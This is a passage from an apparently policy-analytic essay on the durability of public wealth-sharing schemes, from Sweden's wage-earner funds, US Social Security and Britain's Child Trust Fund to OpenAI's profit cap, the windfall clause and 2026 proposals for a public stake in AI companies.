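| 1996 | about 0.4 | A new state pension fund investing in smaller companies |

The total is well above SEK 20 billion because share prices rose sharply before the sales were complete. The companies that had paid the most profit tax became major owners of Atle and Bure, so part of the money went back to employers. Bure later invested heavily in private hospitals and schools. The pension system, which the funds had belonged to, got less than 2% of the money.

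The research foundations were designed to make it harder to revive the funds. Parliament had been able to abolish the funds with an ordinary law because their boards were state agencies. A foundation, however, owns its assets and has to use them for the purpose in its charter.

The Social Democrats tested this protection after they returned to power in 1994. The eleven foundations had well over SEK 20 billion by 1996, when Läkartidningen, a medical journal, reported that education minister Carl Tham wanted the power to appoint and dismiss the boards of ten of them. The government already appointed the board of the eleventh. In the debate on the bill (Riksdag, 1996), the Centre Party offered to let ministers choose up to a third of each board, but the government passed its own version with the Left Party.

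According to Regeringen's *Ökad frihet för vissa stiftelser som finansierar forskning*, the new law let the government rewrite the charters of state-created foundations, except for the clauses on their purpose. The government also expected that better coordination of research funding would free money in its own budget. This was a mild form of diversion, because the foundations still paid for research while the state could spend less on it. In 2010 a later government moved to give up its right to appoint every board member.

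The foundations have lasted far longer than the funds that paid for them. The Knowledge Foundation started with SEK 3.6 billion in 1994 and has since financed projects worth more than SEK 12 billion. A foundation whose charter required equal payments to every resident might be similarly hard to abolish, but later legislators could change its board or purpose, as they could with any independent trustee.

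### Why so few people defended the funds

The timing only partly supports the usual explanation that the employers' campaign defeated the plan. Ikebe (2022), in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, shows that most of the campaign came after the party had removed the plan's radical parts. He blames party leaders who preferred a mixed economy and members who were too poorly organised to overrule them. Feldt's version, without the share transfer, appeared in February 1981, before the sharp fall in public support and more than two years before the march. But the first wave of the campaign began in April 1978, when the joint proposal still included the transfer and the party had already lost an election. Its leaders may have been reacting to opposition they expected to grow. The campaign probably did more to make the later funds unpopular than to weaken the original plan.

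Warner explains in *What is it actually about?* that the two sides fought with different energy because owners saw the funds as a threat to their own existence, while most voters and union members saw them as remote from daily life. The funds never paid individuals directly. By Bildt's figures, they contributed 0.38% of pension spending in their first five years, or SEK 19 of a monthly pension of SEK 5,000.

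Paying the returns out to people would not have done much to protect funds of that size. A real return of 3% on SEK 20 billion is SEK 600 million a year, or about 90 kronor for each of the 6.5 million people who could have claimed the savings bonus. Voters can come to defend payments they receive, as they have with US Social Security, but the payments have to be large enough for people to miss.

Fear of union control mattered most for the original plan. Employers kept up their yearly protests until 1991, even after the threat of a takeover was gone. However, the share of entrepreneurs who called the funds the biggest threat fell from 72% in 1983 to 14% in 1988. Norway avoided this conflict because its fund buys small stakes in companies around the world and does not try to run them.

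The slow build-up of shares made all of these problems worse. Sweden held elections every three years, so a 35-year transfer would have had to survive about eleven. If opponents had a one-in-four chance of winning each election and abolished the funds when they won, the plan had about a 4% chance of reaching majority ownership. A faster transfer would have faced fewer elections but frightened owners more. A fund for AI income could start with a large block of shares, pay everyone a noticeable dividend from the first year, and give the voting rights to someone other than the government or a union. Meidner would probably have rejected that design, because he wanted workers to have power as well as money.

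## US Social Security: ninety years of payments under a law that can be repealed

Social Security, the US public pension scheme, paid 70 million people in December 2025, and politicians have found it very hard to cut. Sweden's wage-earner funds, by contrast, never paid anyone directly, and few people defended them. No constitutional clause protects Social Security. The 1935 act that created it reserves to Congress the right to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision", so an ordinary law could end it.

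Employees and employers each pay 6.2% of wages up to a yearly limit, and Congress has earmarked the money for Social Security. In 2025, 185 million people paid in, according to the Social Security Board of Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). Most of the money goes to people who have retired or become disabled, and two trust funds hold any surplus in government bonds. Workers who earn more over their careers receive larger pensions, so a pension feels like a return on what they paid. Senator Walter George told Congress in 1956 that it was "an earned right based upon the contributions and earnings of the individual".

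### Whether contributors own their pensions

Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913. He and his employers paid Social Security taxes from December 1936 to January 1955, and in November 1955 he qualified for a pension of $55.60 a month. Eight months later the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. His payments stopped because a 1954 law ended the pensions of people deported on this and certain other grounds.

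Nestor sued, and a district court agreed that the government had taken his property. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), by five votes to four according to Oyez. Justice Harlan's majority opinion contrasts Social Security with a private annuity, whose buyer has a contract and receives income because of the premiums she paid. A Social Security pension depends on a worker's earnings record, not on the tax he paid. Harlan also reasoned that a program meant to run indefinitely rests on economic forecasts that will prove partly wrong, and that property rights in benefits would stop Congress from adjusting the program. Congress had reserved the power to make such changes from the start.

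Congress may not take contributors' benefits away arbitrarily, but a law fails this test only if it is "utterly lacking in rational justification". Harlan's justification was that deported pensioners do not spend their money in the American economy. He did not think it mattered that the law let citizens living abroad keep their pensions.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, accepted that Congress could close the scheme to new members or stop adding to its obligations, but he thought it could not take back what people had already paid for. In 1934 the court had unanimously stopped Congress from cancelling soldiers' insurance contracts, and Black saw no real difference between those contracts and Social Security. "People who pay premiums for insurance usually think they are paying for insurance," he wrote.

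The ruling allows Congress to exclude an unpopular group from Social Security by ordinary law while keeping the program for everyone else. It made no big headlines, and most Americans probably kept believing they had a right to their pensions. That belief has protected their pensions better than the courts would have.

### How the scheme created its defenders

In Social Security's early decades, older Americans were the least politically active age group. By the early 1980s they voted, gave to campaigns and contacted officials more than younger people did. The political scientist Campbell, in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, attributes much of this change to Social Security itself. Pensions gave older people money, free time and a reason to follow what the government did. They also turned old age into a shared identity that parties and interest groups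 could appeal to.

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviews other cases in which "policies produce politics". After Congress improved pensions for Civil War veterans, for example, the veterans organised to demand more. AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, attracted members by selling them health insurance that filled gaps in public provision. No mass organisations of older people existed when Social Security began.

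Pierson also describes a barrier to abolition that does not depend on lobbying. Workers' contributions pay for other people's pensions. If the government replaced Social Security with private savings, workers would have to save for their own retirement while still paying for people who had already retired. This "double-payment problem" helped to stop President Reagan from restructuring public pensions in the 1980s. Margaret Thatcher had more success in Britain, where the earnings-related state pension was newer and fewer people had come to depend on it.

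The best evidence that Social Security made older people more politically active comes from those with low incomes. Although richer Americans participate more on most issues, poorer pensioners are more likely than rich ones to vote and write to their representatives over Social Security. Dependence on the pension explains this pattern, while rising wealth or education among older people would not. Campbell (2012) notes in *Policy Makes Mass Politics* that the poorest two-fifths of older Americans get nearly all their income from it. She also warns that most of this research cannot firmly establish cause and effect, because researchers cannot assign people to programmes at random and the members of two programmes may have differed from the start.

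Campbell finds that benefits are more likely to gain supporters when they are large, visible, long-lasting and seen by recipients as earned. US welfare payments to poor families were small and depended on caseworkers' judgement, and recipients became less likely to take part in politics. Alaska's dividend had hundreds of thousands of recipients, but it was a small part of most households' income. Social Security provides more than half of the average older American's income.

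Voters may also punish welfare cuts less than this theory assumes. Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer (2019), in *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years*, cite several studies in which voters did not consistently punish governments that cut welfare. However, politicians mostly act as if voters will punish them, and this fear can protect a scheme even if it is exaggerated.

### The rescue of 1983

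Social Security had spent more than it collected since 1975, and without a new law it could not have paid benefits on time starting in July 1983. Reagan's administration proposed cuts in 1981, including lower pensions for people who retired early. Older people protested, and Congress gave the package little serious attention. Reagan then set up a bipartisan commission.

Twelve of its fifteen members agreed on a plan in January 1983, and Reagan signed the law on 20 April, about ten weeks before the money would have run short. Svahn and Ross, in *Social Security Amendments of 1983*, list the main changes:

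- Pensioners waited six months longer for their cost-of-living increase, from July 1983 to January 1984, and later increases also moved to January.
- Workers and employers paid payroll tax increases earlier than planned.
- People with higher incomes had to count up to half of their benefits as taxable income.
- New federal employees and the staff of nonprofit organisations joined the scheme and began paying in.
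- The age for a full pension would rise gradually from 65 to 66 in 2009 and 67 in 2027.

Raising the pension age was a large cut, but Congress delayed it for so long that nobody near retirement lost anything. The first people to wait until 67 were 23 when Reagan signed the law, so they had decades to prepare and little reason to campaign about a pension they would not claim until 2027.

Defenders of Social Security therefore made sudden cuts too risky for Congress, but could not prevent all cuts. Congress spread the cost among workers, employers, current pensioners and young people who were paying little attention. A constitutional guarantee of the 1982 benefits might have worked less well, because it would have ruled out this compromise.

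### The private accounts of 2005

President George W. Bush proposed letting workers born in 1950 or later put up to 4% of their covered wages into personal investment accounts. In return, they would give up part of their ordinary pension, equal to their contributions plus interest at 3% a year above inflation. With administrative costs, an account had to earn 3.3% a year to break even, as Haltzel (2005) explains in *Social Security Reform*. In one of her examples, a woman who contributes for ten years and earns 4.6% gains about $8 a month on a pension of $654. At the 2.7% return that the scheme's actuaries used to adjust for risk, workers would have lost a small amount.

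Bush promised that the accounts would belong to the workers and that "the government can never take it away". This addressed the weakness that Nestor's case had exposed. But workers would have had to give up part of a guaranteed pension to own an uncertain one, and most did not want to. In a December 2004 survey, 42% supported private accounts, but only 23% did if the accounts meant a lower guaranteed benefit (Galston 2007, *Why President Bush's 2005 Social Security Initiative Failed*).

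Bush's plan exempted everyone over 55, yet AARP spent tens of millions of dollars fighting it. Younger adults were about as attached to Social Security as their parents were. The double-payment problem also returned, because the government would have needed at least $1 trillion to keep paying current pensions while workers diverted their taxes. Bush toured the country to promote the plan, but disapproval of his handling of the issue rose from 48% to 64% between his State of the Union address and June. By October he had acknowledged defeat.

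The failure of Bush's plan is good evidence for the theory, but not conclusive. Galston also blames Bush's narrow election victory, his failure to consult Congress, and flaws in the plan. Its accounts would have done nothing to close Social Security's funding gap and would probably have widened it.

### Britain's Child Trust Fund

Britain's Labour government took the opposite approach in 2005, when it introduced an investment account for every eligible child born since September 2002. The state put in £250 at birth and another £250 for children from poorer families, according to the explanatory notes to the *Savings Accounts and Health in Pregnancy Grant Act 2010*. Children could not withdraw the money until they turned 18.

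Labour lost power in May 2010. On 24 May, less than three weeks after the election, the new government announced that it would reduce and then stop the payments, later citing the need to cut the budget deficit (Hansard's *Written Statements* (2010)). Parliament closed the scheme to children born from January 2011. The heads of two children's charities protested unsuccessfully on behalf of children in care (CYP Now, *Charities call for trust funds for children in care*).

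The oldest account holders were seven when the government announced the closure, too young to vote, and none of them could spend the money until 2020. Children who already had accounts kept them, so their parents had little reason to fight the closure, and the children who would lose most had not been born. As with the original Alaska Native shares, individual ownership did not help children born later. Closing the scheme would have been much harder if it had also made monthly payments to families from the start.

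### The automatic cut in 2032

Social Security's reserves peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), and had fallen to $2.56 trillion by the end of 2025. The Social Security Administration projects in *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2026) that the trust fund for retirement pensions will run out in late 2032. Its income would then cover 78% of benefits, so a pensioner due $2,000 a month would get $1,560.

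Congress could delay this by moving money from the disability fund (American Academy of Actuaries, *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report*, 2026). The combined reserves would last until 2034, when income would cover 83% of benefits, falling to 65% by 2100.

Opponents of a pension normally have to win a vote to cut it, but after 2032 they would only have to block the legislation needed to prevent a cut. The deadline may also help Social Security, because the approaching shortfall in 1983 made both parties compromise, and Bush had no such emergency in 2005. A sudden 22% cut would anger so many voters that Congress will probably act. But the long-run gap is now 4.42% of taxable payroll, more than twice the gap that the 1983 commission set out to close.

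Politicians can also weaken the scheme without cutting benefits. The tax law of July 2025 reduced the income tax that many pensioners pay on their Social Security benefits. Revenue from that tax goes to the scheme's trust funds, so the scheme lost income. Jensen and colleagues describe reducing a welfare state's funding as a way to make later cuts easier, though that may not have been the aim of this law.

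### What happens when wages shrink

Automation would threaten the payroll tax itself. In 2026 Social Security's income, almost all of it from payroll tax, equals 12.91% of taxable payroll, and its costs equal 15.37%. Suppose taxable payroll moves in line with total wages. If output grows by a factor g and the labour share falls from s₀ to s₁, payroll changes by a factor

k = g × s₁/s₀

At today's tax rates, the scheme's income would cover (12.91/15.37)k, or 0.84k, of today's benefits. Covering all of them would take 15.37%/k of payroll. The table assumes an initial labour share of 60%, and keeps the number of pensioners and the purchasing power of their pensions constant.

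| Labour share | Output | Payroll (k) | Benefits covered at today's rates | Share of payroll needed to cover all benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | unchanged | 1.00 | 84% | 15% |
| 50% | unchanged | 0.83 | 70% | 18% |
| 10% | tripled | 0.50 | 42% | 31% |
| 10% | unchanged | 0.17 | 14% | 92% |

If output tripled and the labour share fell to 10%, today's benefits would cost less than 2% of output, down from 5.3% now. The country could easily afford them, but Social Security would have money for less than half of them because it taxes only wages. Its revenue would fall further if a few highly paid people earned most of the remaining wages, because workers pay the tax only on wages up to a yearly limit.

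Automation could also keep people from qualifying for a pension, because a worker needs a minimum number of three-month periods with earnings. Someone who loses her job to automation at 25 and never finds another might not qualify, and her children might never have any earnings to count. Social Security would then exclude a larger share of each successive generation, even if the law didn't change.

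### Whether people would still feel they had earned it

Congress could replace the lost revenue with a tax on AI or on capital. AI companies, rather than recipients, could then say that they had paid for the pensions. Congress could also close the scheme to younger people without asking any worker to pay twice, because companies would be financing the remaining pensions, and the tax could fall as older recipients died.

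The history of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, is more encouraging because it shows that a large, visible benefit can win support even if recipients have not paid for it. In 2003 Congress added cover for prescription drugs and funded it almost entirely from general taxes. More than 80% of older people took at least one prescription medicine, so most of them benefited quickly, and Campbell reports that the new benefit soon had its own defenders. In the late 1980s, by contrast, older people had persuaded Congress to repeal cover for very high medical bills. They would have paid for that cover themselves, and few expected to need it.

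But the drug benefit went to people who were already organised and whom most Americans thought deserving after a lifetime of work. A payment to adults who had never had a job would start without either advantage. Congress could preserve some of the feeling that people have earned their pension by introducing the new tax while most people still work, and by crediting years of study, care for relatives or unemployment as years of earnings. Everyone would then have a record in their own name, although under *Flemming v. Nestor* Congress could still change what it was worth.

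## OpenAI's profit cap and the windfall clause: promises made by companies

Congress must pass an ordinary law to change Social Security, but a company can drop a promise to share its profits as long as the people who could enforce it agree or do nothing.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made such a promise in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned everything above the cap to a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the promise covered a future in which many people might lose their wages. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, while it was still losing money.

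### How the windfall clause works

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a promise that any AI firm could make. The firm would commit early to donating part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The amount depends on the firm's profits as a share of world output, and the preliminary rates work like income tax brackets:

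| Part of the firm's profits, as a share of world output | Fraction donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a firm's annual profits are 2% of that, or $2 trillion. Under the clause, the firm would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the remaining $1 trillion, for a total of $209 billion, or 10.5% of its profits. That rate is close to the 11% of capital income that would replace lost wages if output tripled and the labour share fell to 10%, but the clause would apply it to only one firm's profits.

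The brackets apply to each firm separately, so the clause raises much less when several firms share the profits. Two firms earning $1 trillion each would owe $9 billion each, and together they would donate 91% less than a single firm earning $2 trillion. Ten firms earning $200 billion each would owe $10 billion in total. A firm could also reduce its donation by splitting itself up, unless the contract treated the pieces as one company.

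### Why a firm might sign, and who could enforce it

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge such decisions by what directors knew when they made them. In their example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion a year. They put the expected cost at the time of signing at roughly $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the windfall clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him over $5.3 billion before tax.

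This defence works best for firms that sign early. If the chance of success rises from 1% to 10%, the expected cost rises to about $6.5 billion, and a shorter wait raises it further. Directors who would have signed cheaply in 2019 might struggle to justify signing later, and firms that had already signed would have more reason to try to get out of the commitment.

O'Keefe and colleagues left most questions of enforcement open. Someone other than the firm needs the right to sue to enforce the promise. The firm could make its promise to a charity that distributes the money, and a state attorney general might step in if the charity neglected its duty. Firms that signed together could sue each other, but they would all gain from relaxing the terms. Ordinary people would probably have no right to sue unless the contract gave them one.

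Whoever can enforce a contract can usually also agree to change it, so a charity that had waited twenty years without receiving anything might reasonably accept a smaller, more certain sum. The firm could also move its most profitable work to a foreign subsidiary that never signed, or keep its reported profits low by reinvesting them. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova considers the original clause insufficient for reasons like these. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing wealth from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues share the worry and think careful drafting can close some loopholes but probably cannot stop a firm that intends to break its promise.

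"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" accepts that a tax might be better overall. The clause has two advantages over a tax: it needs the consent of individual firms instead of a political majority, and its money can easily cross borders.

### From a 100-fold limit to ordinary shares

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and raised $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It allowed its first investors to earn up to 100 times what they put in and expected to set lower limits in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). A $10 million investment could therefore return up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch explained. OpenAI did not disclose every limit. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later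 investors would have different terms.

When OpenAI announced its profit cap, it said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. It also warned that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes". The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise over time.

The nonprofit's board had full legal control of the company, but that was not enough when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned after almost all the employees backed him. Critics accused the employees of protecting the value of their own stakes, which OpenAI denied. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes how AI start-ups in general depend unusually heavily on scarce staff and on large technology companies. If these people and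 companies also own shares, they have a reason to weaken a public mission and the power to do it.

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) proposed replacing the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable projects but no longer control the business. After discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control and confirmed that it would remove the limit on returns.

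OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares it would receive.

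### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI needed the two attorneys general not to object, because both supervise the nonprofit. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. The main conditions in that announcement and in the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) are:

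- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of an AI model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The company needs the Foundation's approval to sell itself or change its mission.
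- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, weakens its special voting shares, or moves either headquarters out of the state.

California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. This makes the conditions much harder to drop than the original limit on returns. However, California is entitled to notice but has no veto, and the Foundation's board can give up its special shares.

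The Foundation's independence is also doubtful, because most of its directors sit on the company's board too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, warns that the Foundation's control would mean little if those directors were loyal mainly to the company. Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Experts and advocates told CalMatters (2025) that the company could end up in charge in many ways.

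The conditions protect the Foundation's control better than its share of the money. The California agreement sets no minimum for the Foundation's stake, so issuing new shares could dilute it. The agreement also does not require the Foundation to pay anyone an income.

### How the two arrangements divide a very large profit

Suppose the old limits allowed investors and employees to take $400 billion in total (the real figure is secret), with everything else going to the nonprofit. The table compares that arrangement with a 26% stake for the nonprofit, leaving out the warrant and any smaller stake the nonprofit held before.

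| Total profit paid out over the years | Nonprofit's share under the limit | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $600 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the total is X billion dollars, the two arrangements pay the Foundation the same when X − 400 = 0.26X, or at about $541 billion. The Foundation does better with shares below that total and with the limit above it. At $10 trillion, removing the limit gives investors and employees an extra $7 trillion. The result depends heavily on the secret limits. If they had allowed investors and employees $5 trillion, the Foundation would do better with shares until the total reached about $6.8 trillion.

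Shares also have value immediately, whereas under the profit cap the nonprofit might have waited decades for investors to collect their full returns. Taylor (2025), who chairs the Foundation's board, stresses in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation can now obtain large resources before AGI arrives. Taylor also announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and technical work on reducing AI's risks.

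### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

OpenAI's main reason for changing its structure was the need to raise money. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Without enough capital, they argued, OpenAI would fall behind companies with no charitable mission, and AGI might end up serving a few powerful people.

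This is a serious argument, since a claim on all the profits of a failed company is worth nothing. But in the $10 trillion example, the nonprofit would have been better off keeping the limit unless the limit reduced OpenAI's total profit by more than 70%. OpenAI was also trying to win approval when it described its investors' demands, and it did not name the investors.

Altman gave employees a different reason. He wrote that the limit had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But if competition keeps profits modest, the limit never applies and costs investors nothing. It costs them a lot only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the case it was meant for. Investors may still pay a lot for a small chance of such profits, and they could buy that chance from OpenAI's rivals without a limit. A law that limited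 returns at every AI company would not have put OpenAI at this disadvantage.

Not For Private Gain (2025) warned in May that dropping the limit would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth from the public to investors. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by thezvi, argues that the nonprofit gave up most of the profit interests in a company worth over $500 billion. After the deal, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal, but still a loss for the public unless the shares and warrant were worth as much as the old claim. It also objected that the warrant rewards the Foundation for a tenfold rise in the share price, even though the Foundation is supposed to stop unsafe releases.

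The investors had leverage because they could withhold their money, and Microsoft could bargain over its existing contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The public had only the attorneys general to bargain for it, and they won real concessions on safety and control but did not preserve the profit cap.

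### The lawsuit and the delayed share offering

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs a competing AI business, sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the claim at $150 billion. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. That finding did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors.

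In June OpenAI filed confidential papers for a public share offering (O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The company was then valued at $852 billion, at which an undiluted 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion. Later that month, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September Altman ruled out an offering in 2026 and gave a different reason, telling Fortune that OpenAI could do the necessary safety work more easily as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

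A public offering would let pension savers and funds such as Norway's buy shares in OpenAI. It would also make it much harder to introduce a new limit on returns, because the new shareholders would have paid for the right to unlimited profits.

### A dividend for people in other countries

A national tax or fund would probably leave out most of the world. Altman's 2021 proposal for a public fund of company shares would have paid only US citizens. Yelizarova proposes an international fund that would give each person a legal claim to regular payments, starting in the poorest communities and expanding as the fund grows. One of her models is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue and holds children's shares in trust until they are adults.

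She considers several ways to pay for it:

- The fund could acquire shares in AI companies and their suppliers, but it would have to buy early and guess which ones will earn the profits.
- AI providers could require companies that replace much of their workforce to pay into the fund. The providers would then have to enforce this against their own customers.
- Governments could tax AI profits and pass some of the revenue on, if their voters allowed it.

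People outside the countries where AI firms are based have a strong case for help. Many work in export industries that automation could bring back to rich countries, and their governments have little power to tax foreign AI companies. Yelizarova cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Only $1.7 trillion of that, or 11%, would go to developing countries other than China.

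The $209 billion from the windfall clause example would come to $26 a year for each of eight billion people. If it went only to the poorest 700 million, they would receive about $300 each, or five months' income for someone living on $2 a day. The OpenAI Foundation's original stake was worth about $16 for each person in the world. If the foundation spent 3% of the stake a year, as Norway does with its oil fund, each person's share would be about 50 cents.

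Paying the poorest people first makes the best use of a small fund, but it leaves the fund with few defenders. Unlike an American pensioner, a farmer in Malawi who received $300 a year from American AI companies could not vote in the United States, and the US government would lose little by stopping the payment. Holding the fund's assets in many countries would make them harder for any one government to seize, as was the case with Kuwait's overseas reserve in 1990, but it would not make a company or a government keep paying in.

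## Proposals of 2026 for a public stake in AI companies

OpenAI could remove its profit cap because it needed agreement only from its investors and two attorneys general. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill that would require every large AI company to give half of its shares to a federal fund, whether or not the company agreed. President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefer smaller stakes that companies would give by agreement.

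Sanders estimates that his fund would start with $7 trillion, about three times the size of Norway's. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to a committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

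### Half of every large AI company

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would have companies pay its 50% tax in newly issued shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. The company would have to match the number of shares in every class, so its founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60%.

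The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI, including revenue from data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), this definition would include Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to move their AI business into a separate company with its own directors, and would pay the tax only on that part. That is very little time to divide a company like Amazon, whose data centres serve both AI developers and ordinary businesses.

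Sanders argues that the public deserves half because companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. The law professor Ilya Somin replies, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), that nearly every product, including houses and refrigerators, builds on earlier people's knowledge. If a company illegally copied a novelist's work, she should sue for damages, since a federal fund would not compensate her in particular. This is a good reply to Sanders's argument about training data, but a government can tax a windfall without showing that anyone stole it, and automation rent would be just as large if every author had been paid.

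### Who would vote the shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund. The president would nominate its seven members, four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the speaker of the House. The Senate would have to confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies or work for one in the five years after leaving the commission.

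The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. Exactly half the votes would let it block almost any proposal, and pass almost any with the support of one other shareholder.

The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when doing so costs shareholders money. These goals can conflict with paying a dividend. If the directors stopped a company from selling software that replaces accountants, the accountants would keep their jobs for a while, but the fund would earn less.

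### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a person

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people. But the figure assumes that Congress spends the whole payout on cheques, and the bill also lists health care, education, housing and the environment as uses.

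The source of the cash is less clear. Shareholders get cash from dividends or from selling shares, and under the bill no payout may require the fund to sell. To cover the payout with dividends alone, the companies would have to distribute 5% of their value to all their shareholders each year, which is $700 billion for companies worth $14 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts this year's AI investment in the United States at close to $600 billion, so dividends on that scale would compete directly with building more AI. If the companies paid out 1% of their value instead, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person.

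In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the bill as putting their own idea into practice and suggest that the fund could regularly sell some shares. If it sold 4% of its shares every year to top up a 1% dividend, its 50% stake would fall to 25% in 17 years. The fund would keep its value only if share prices rose about 4% a year.

The starting figure of $7 trillion also depends on share prices that were historically high in August 2026. If those prices halved, the payment would fall to about $500. Sanders's office stresses that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would lose no money it had put in, but families who relied on the payment would have less to live on.

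### Smaller stakes by agreement

In April 2026, two months before the Sanders bill, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces, including people who own no investments. According to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, OpenAI might donate some of its own shares to start the fund. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting a 5% stake from each leading AI company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its stake would be worth $43 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give every American about $6 a year.

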